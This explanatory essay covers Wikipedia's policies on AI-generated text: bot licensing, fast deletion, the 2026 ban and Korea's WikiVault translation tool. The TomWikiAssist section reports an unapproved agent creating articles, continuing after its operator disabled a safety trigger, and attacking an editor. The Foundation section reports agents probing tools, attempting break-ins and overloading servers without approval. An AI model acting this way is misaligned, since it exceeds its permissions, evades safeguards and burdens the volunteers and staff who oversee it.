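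Godot might have turned down some of those improvements anyway, and accepting them would have taken reviewers' time. But Godot's maintainers worry about beginners who learn nothing, and that hardly applies to de Icaza, who has led large open-source projects since the 1990s. He thinks the rule encourages people like him not to mention AI. If he had not mentioned using it, a reviewer would have seen a short, tested fix from a well-known programmer and might well have merged it.

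## Wikipedia: banning generated text while licensing bots

Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit an article, and most edits appear before anyone checks them. Volunteers called patrollers review new pages, and other editors watch for bad changes to existing ones. A false paragraph that they overlook misleads readers until someone removes it, whereas a software patch that a maintainer ignores never reaches users.

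Ignoring submissions is therefore much worse for Wikipedia than for a software project. In the reviewer-hours example, where five of 100 submissions were good, reviewing them all lost 105 hours and ignoring them lost nothing. If all 100 go straight into an encyclopedia, the five good ones are worth 20 hours each and the 95 bad ones do 10 hours of harm each, so ignoring them loses a net 850 hours.

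A ban helps if people obey it, or if it lets editors remove text faster than they could review it. If editors could recognise and delete each of the 100 submissions in six minutes, they would spend only 10 hours on them. But if 15 of the 100 were good, deleting them all would also lose the 85 hours that full review would gain.

### How Wikipedia licenses bots

English Wikipedia has allowed bots, programs that edit without a person deciding on each change, since 2002. An early one, rambot, turned census data into short articles about American towns. ClueBot NG has used a neural network to remove vandalism since 2010.

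Wikipedia's bot policy requires operators to get approval before running a bot. The operator, who should be an experienced editor in good standing, creates a separate account that is clearly labelled as automated and identifies its owner. The operator then describes the task precisely and shows that other editors want it done. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of technically skilled editors, usually allows a short, closely watched trial. If the trial goes well, the group approves that task. A completely new task usually needs another request. The operator must answer questions about the bot and repair any damage it does.

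Any administrator can block an account that runs automated tasks without approval. The policy quotes an editor who compares approval to a driving licence. Drivers can get into trouble for not having one, even if they drive well, and can still lose it once they have it.

Licensing takes little time per edit when a bot repeats one task. If volunteers spend ten hours on a request and the bot then makes 50,000 edits, approval takes less than a second per edit. A trial is informative because the bot's later edits resemble the ones people checked. If volunteers spent the same ten hours on an agent that writes 20 articles, approval would take half an hour per article. A trial would also be less informative, because a sound article about a town would reveal little about the quality of the agent's next article, on a medical treatment.

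The policy also keeps bots from most work that requires judgement. Unsupervised bots generally may not even correct spelling, because nobody can foresee every case in which the correction would be wrong. They may, however, remove vandalism if the community accepts their rate of false positives. Creating articles on a large scale always requires approval. An agent meant to write articles unsupervised would therefore have had little chance of a licence even before the ban on generated text.

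### From cleanup to fast deletion

After ChatGPT's release, people could paste generated text into Wikipedia from ordinary accounts, which the bot rules were not designed to control. In 2023 the community thought a ban on AI would be too harsh because some editors found AI useful. That year volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup to find and repair bad AI text, and they wrote a guide to its typical signs. Detectors set to flag 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, flagged about 5% of roughly 3,000 articles created in August 2024.

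Deleting a bad article took much longer than generating one. Unless an article met one of a few narrow tests, editors had to discuss its deletion for about a week while it stayed online. If 20 people a day each wasted three minutes reading it, they would lose seven hours over that week, on top of the time editors spent arguing about it.

In August 2025 English Wikipedia let administrators delete some AI-generated pages without that discussion. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the argument that editors must be able to remove bogus content as quickly as people can generate it. The rule covers pages with evidence that nobody reviewed the AI's output. One kind of evidence is text addressed to the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". The others are references to publications that don't exist and citations that have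 nothing to do with the subject.

These signs, like the signs of carelessness that arXiv penalizes, are easy to check but also easy to remove. Ilyas Lebleu, who founded AI Cleanup, called fast deletion a "band-aid" because other AI articles still had to go through the week-long process.

### Why editors adopted a general rule

Willison (2025) quotes a Wikipedia guideline, adopted on 24 November 2025, against using large language models to create articles "from scratch". The guideline did not specify whether editors could use one to add a section to an existing article or rewrite a poor one. On 20 March 2026 editors replaced it with a broader rule. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, with exceptions for copyediting and translation.

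Reports put the vote at either 44 to 2 or 40 to 2. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors, which fits both counts. The outcome of a Wikipedia discussion also depends on the strength of the arguments, so the four-vote difference matters little. Either way, a few dozen people set a rule for everyone who edits the English edition.

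The guideline's stated reason is that generated text often violates Wikipedia's core policies. One of these is verifiability, which means that readers must be able to check what an article says against reliable sources. Wiki Education, an organisation that helps students and others contribute to Wikipedia, found many violations of this policy. Its review of 2025, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, reports that the detector Pangram flagged 178 (5.8%) of 3,078 articles created through the organisation's programmes since 2022. Wiki Education uses Pangram because flagged text is very likely to fail verification, according to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia*.

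Unsupported text is harder to catch than an invented reference, because an editor has to read the cited source to find out that it doesn't support the sentence. At five minutes per citation, checking an article with 30 citations takes two and a half hours. Under the general rule, an editor who found three unsupported sentences among the first five, along with clear signs of AI, could remove the generated text after 25 minutes.

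Editors were also running out of time to handle cases individually. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an account of editors "being overwhelmed" as more and more reports to administrators involved language models. In Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026), one editor said the mood had shifted from "cautious optimism" to "genuine worry".

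Fairness to other volunteers was another consideration. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an "informal social contract" in which people put significant effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. Someone who pastes in unchecked text breaks that agreement even if a few sentences are useful. The essay's standard for AI-assisted edits is still whether each one is a net benefit to the encyclopedia. Under the guideline, editors don't have to apply that standard to every generated paragraph.

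### Exceptions and accusations based on style

Editors may ask a language model to suggest improvements to their own writing and use some of them after checking, provided the model adds no content of its own. According to the guideline, the model may change the meaning of a sentence so that the cited source no longer supports it. Zig forbids even this help.

Editors may also use a model to translate articles from other language editions, but only if they know the original language well enough to check the result. This condition addresses a problem editors had already encountered. Data Phoenix reports that paid translators published chatbot translations without reviewing them.

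Both exceptions let an editor compare the output with an existing text, which is usually quicker than researching every claim. But an accurate translation will repeat any mistake in the original article. Wiki Education discourages its participants from using either exception, perhaps because beginners are less likely to notice when a model has changed the meaning.

The exceptions also make it harder to infer misconduct from a detector's result, because even a detector without the false positives measured at Stack Overflow could not tell a forbidden draft from a permitted translation. According to the guideline, some people naturally write like a language model, and sanctions should rest on evidence beyond style. Editors should consider whether the text follows the core policies and what else the person has recently written.

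This protects innocent editors, but it also means the ban is enforced mainly against careless use. Someone who generates a paragraph, checks every sentence against its source and removes the usual signs of AI has still broken the rule, but editors have little evidence to use against them. It is easier to sanction someone who doesn't check the sources.

### Estimates of AI text in new articles

IEEE Spectrum reported estimates, made with Pangram, that AI text made up about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15 to 16% in early 2026. The decline is encouraging, but the March guideline cannot explain all of it because it did not exist for much of early 2026. The fast deletion rule, the narrower November guideline and a filter introduced in December to log possible AI text could all have contributed.

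The share could also fall even if the amount of AI text did not. If people created 200 AI pages and 800 human ones in one period, then 200 AI pages and 1,090 human ones in the next, the AI share would fall from 20% to 15.5%. Some writers might also have begun to edit generated text until the detector missed it. A better test of the guideline would compare several months before and after March on the number of AI pages, the time editors spent on them and the share of bad text that survived.

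New software will complicate later comparisons. In September 2026 English Wikipedia added a filter for citations that may come from AI and began to warn people who paste text containing traces of the major chatbots. Other language editions got the same warning in October. The warning may help people who don't know the rule.

### TomWikiAssist

In early March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist created several articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting, including one on Long Bets. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* calls that article a competent summary that might have passed a casual review. Patrollers recognised the writing as AI-generated on 6 March. When they raised the issue, the account disclosed that it was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude and running on OpenClaw, software for autonomous agents.

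The agent had not been approved as a bot, and creating articles from scratch also broke the November guideline. One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped replying. Another editor blocked the account. Several days later, an editor asked on the agent's discussion page what its purpose had been. The agent answered at length and named its supposed operator. This time the string had no effect, apparently because the operator had changed the code.

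The agent then posted a complaint accusing an editor of incivility and harassment, and administrators removed its access to the discussion page. It also wrote about the dispute on a blog. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that one post defended the edits by saying they cited verifiable sources. The blogging may not have been entirely the agent's idea, since its operator later told reporters that he "might have suggested" writing about the experience, according to Gizmodo.

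Some editors said the existing rule against "bot-like editing" already covered agents, while others pointed out that an agent can work as slowly as a person. The bot policy's definition does not depend on speed, so it covers slow agents too. But they are harder to spot than traditional bots, which editors can often recognize by their hundreds of similar changes. An agent that writes one article a day looks much like a volunteer.

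Licensing also depends on finding a responsible person. TomWikiAssist gave a name, but editors could not assume it was correct, and Wikipedia's privacy rules restrict disclosing people's identities. On 19 March editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and used home internet connections that disguised its origin. They blocked it too. Both accounts were fairly easy to catch, so editors cannot estimate from these cases how many better-disguised agents there are.

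### The Wikimedia Foundation's findings

On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, published an investigation into agents it believes OpenAI operated. According to the findings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the agents had edited several of the foundation's wikis without anyone seeking approval. Almost all the edits were tests in sandboxes, which are practice areas, and none appeared on pages meant for general readers.

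English Wikipedia's bot policy allows testing in sandboxes without approval, as long as the edits are few and infrequent. Some of the agents' edits might therefore have been acceptable from an ordinary bot developer. A few were more serious. They changed the settings of a citation tool, and the foundation believes they were attempts to use it to fetch data from other services. Agents also tried and failed to break into a note-taking tool that the foundation hosts.

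The agents also made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of database queries. The foundation says this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of its query service in May. It found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

A ban on generated text does not prevent this kind of burden, because an agent can overload a server without writing any article text. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that investigating the activity took considerable effort and that staff increasingly have to clean up after agents. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. The foundation wants AI companies to make their agents easy to identify so that websites can decide how to handle them. Without that identification, the licensing system works only for operators who choose to apply.

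### WikiVault on Korean Wikipedia

Korean Wikipedia's editors adopted a language model instead of banning one. By one editor's comparison, Korean Wikipedia has about 10% as many articles as English Wikipedia but only about 2.5% as many active contributors, so each contributor has roughly four times as many articles to look after. Many subjects also have few sources in Korean, so editors rely heavily on translation from English.

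A Korean editor developed a tool called WikiVault, with money and other support from Wikimedia Korea, a local association. The tool translates an English article and adapts its links, citations and formatting for Korean Wikipedia. An editor then compares the two versions side by side, revises the translation and publishes it. WikiVault can also find sources and draft a short article on a new subject.

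The developers added several safeguards. Editors had to switch the tool on in their settings, which discouraged casual use. A notice made them responsible for reviewing each translation, and Wikipedia's software tagged every edit made with WikiVault. The developers did not announce the project before people could try it, because they feared an exhausting argument about AI in general. They planned to withdraw the tool if the response was bad.

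In *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) followed the tool's use from its launch on 1 May 2025 to 23 February 2026. They interviewed ten of its 55 users and analysed Korean Wikipedia's edit records, where the tags let them identify AI-assisted work without a detector.

| | Total on Korean Wikipedia | Made with WikiVault | WikiVault's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
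| Editors | 49,080 | 55 | 0.11% |
| Edits | 1,513,717 | 9,566 | 0.63% |
| New articles | 68,642 | 7,607 | 11.1% |
| Text added, in megabytes | 814 | 220 | 27.0% |

Edits made with WikiVault added, on average, about 58 times as much text as edits made without it. Nearly 80% of its users had made more than 1,000 edits before first trying it, so the tool mostly let experienced editors do more. One newcomer, however, said that without it he might have given up on learning Wikipedia's technical conventions.

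The researchers also compared 4,360 articles created with WikiVault to others created in the same week on the same broad topic, all with an English counterpart. The WikiVault articles were 68% longer at first and still 65% longer after 12 weeks. They had about 30% more readers in the first two weeks, but only about half as many by weeks 11 and 12. Four weeks after editors used the tool to expand 1,767 existing articles, those articles had about twice as many readers as similar ones, though the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.8.

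### WikiVault's review backlog

Some users compared each translation carefully with the original, but another usually published immediately and planned to check later. WikiVault produced about 180 new articles a week. If each took half an hour to check, the checking would take 90 hours a week, or more than four hours for each of the roughly 20 people who used the tool in an average month. They could perhaps have managed this, but the tool let them start a new article before they had finished checking the last one.

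A backlog of unreviewed translations built up, and one interviewee counted 3,366 articles in that category. If each took half an hour to check, 20 volunteers working two hours a week would need about ten months to clear the backlog, even if nobody added more. Editors created a separate list for WikiVault articles and formed a team to check them.

The edit records show some of this extra work. In the week after someone expanded an existing article with WikiVault, the chance of another human edit was 8.2 percentage points higher than for similar articles, and the chance that someone removed text was 5.4 points higher. Both differences faded within about a month. Some of these edits may have been the WikiVault user's own corrections.

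Editors were 13.7 percentage points more likely to remove text from new WikiVault articles than from similar ones in the week the articles were created. A week later, the WikiVault articles were 2 points less likely to receive any human edit. They may have needed little correction, or nobody may have been checking them. The backlog makes the second explanation at least plausible.

By early 2026, one editor feared that the problem would lead to a proposal to ban AI and suggested limiting its use instead. On 23 February, the community introduced a daily limit for each user. The study's data end that day, so they can't be used to measure the limit's effect. Korean Wikipedia could instead limit how many unreviewed translations each editor has at once, much as curl limits open pull requests. That would let careful editors continue at their own pace and stop others from adding to the backlog.

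### What the Korean evidence leaves open

At least 98.6% of the edits made with WikiVault were translations, for which English Wikipedia also allows language models under certain conditions. The study is therefore better evidence on that exception than on the ban on original text. Editors seldom used the drafting feature, but their experience gives some support to the English rule. One used it to start an article about a Korean stew, but the tool relied on blogs and columns that Wikipedia does not accept, so the editor had to find new sources. Another often discarded its drafts because the references were unreliable.

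WikiVault also carried over the choices English Wikipedia's editors had made about what to include. Some editors began to treat English Wikipedia's style and choice of information as correct for Korean readers too. Others responded by working more on local subjects, and one travelled to two historic towns to collect photographs and materials. The amount of text added to articles without an English counterpart stayed fairly stable, but this might change if more people used the tool.

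Song and colleagues did not measure whether the translations were accurate, so longer articles are not necessarily better. Their matched comparisons also cannot rule out that WikiVault's users chose unusual subjects. They interviewed only people who had used the tool. One interviewee later joined the research team but did not analyse their own interview.

Other editions may not be able to repeat Korean Wikipedia's experiment, and German Wikipedia has considered an outright prohibition. A community where many newcomers used such a tool would probably get worse translations than Korean Wikipedia got from its veterans, and would need its own experienced editors to check them. WikiVault's tags are useful only while people use the approved tool, since someone can paste in a chatbot's translation without leaving a record of it.
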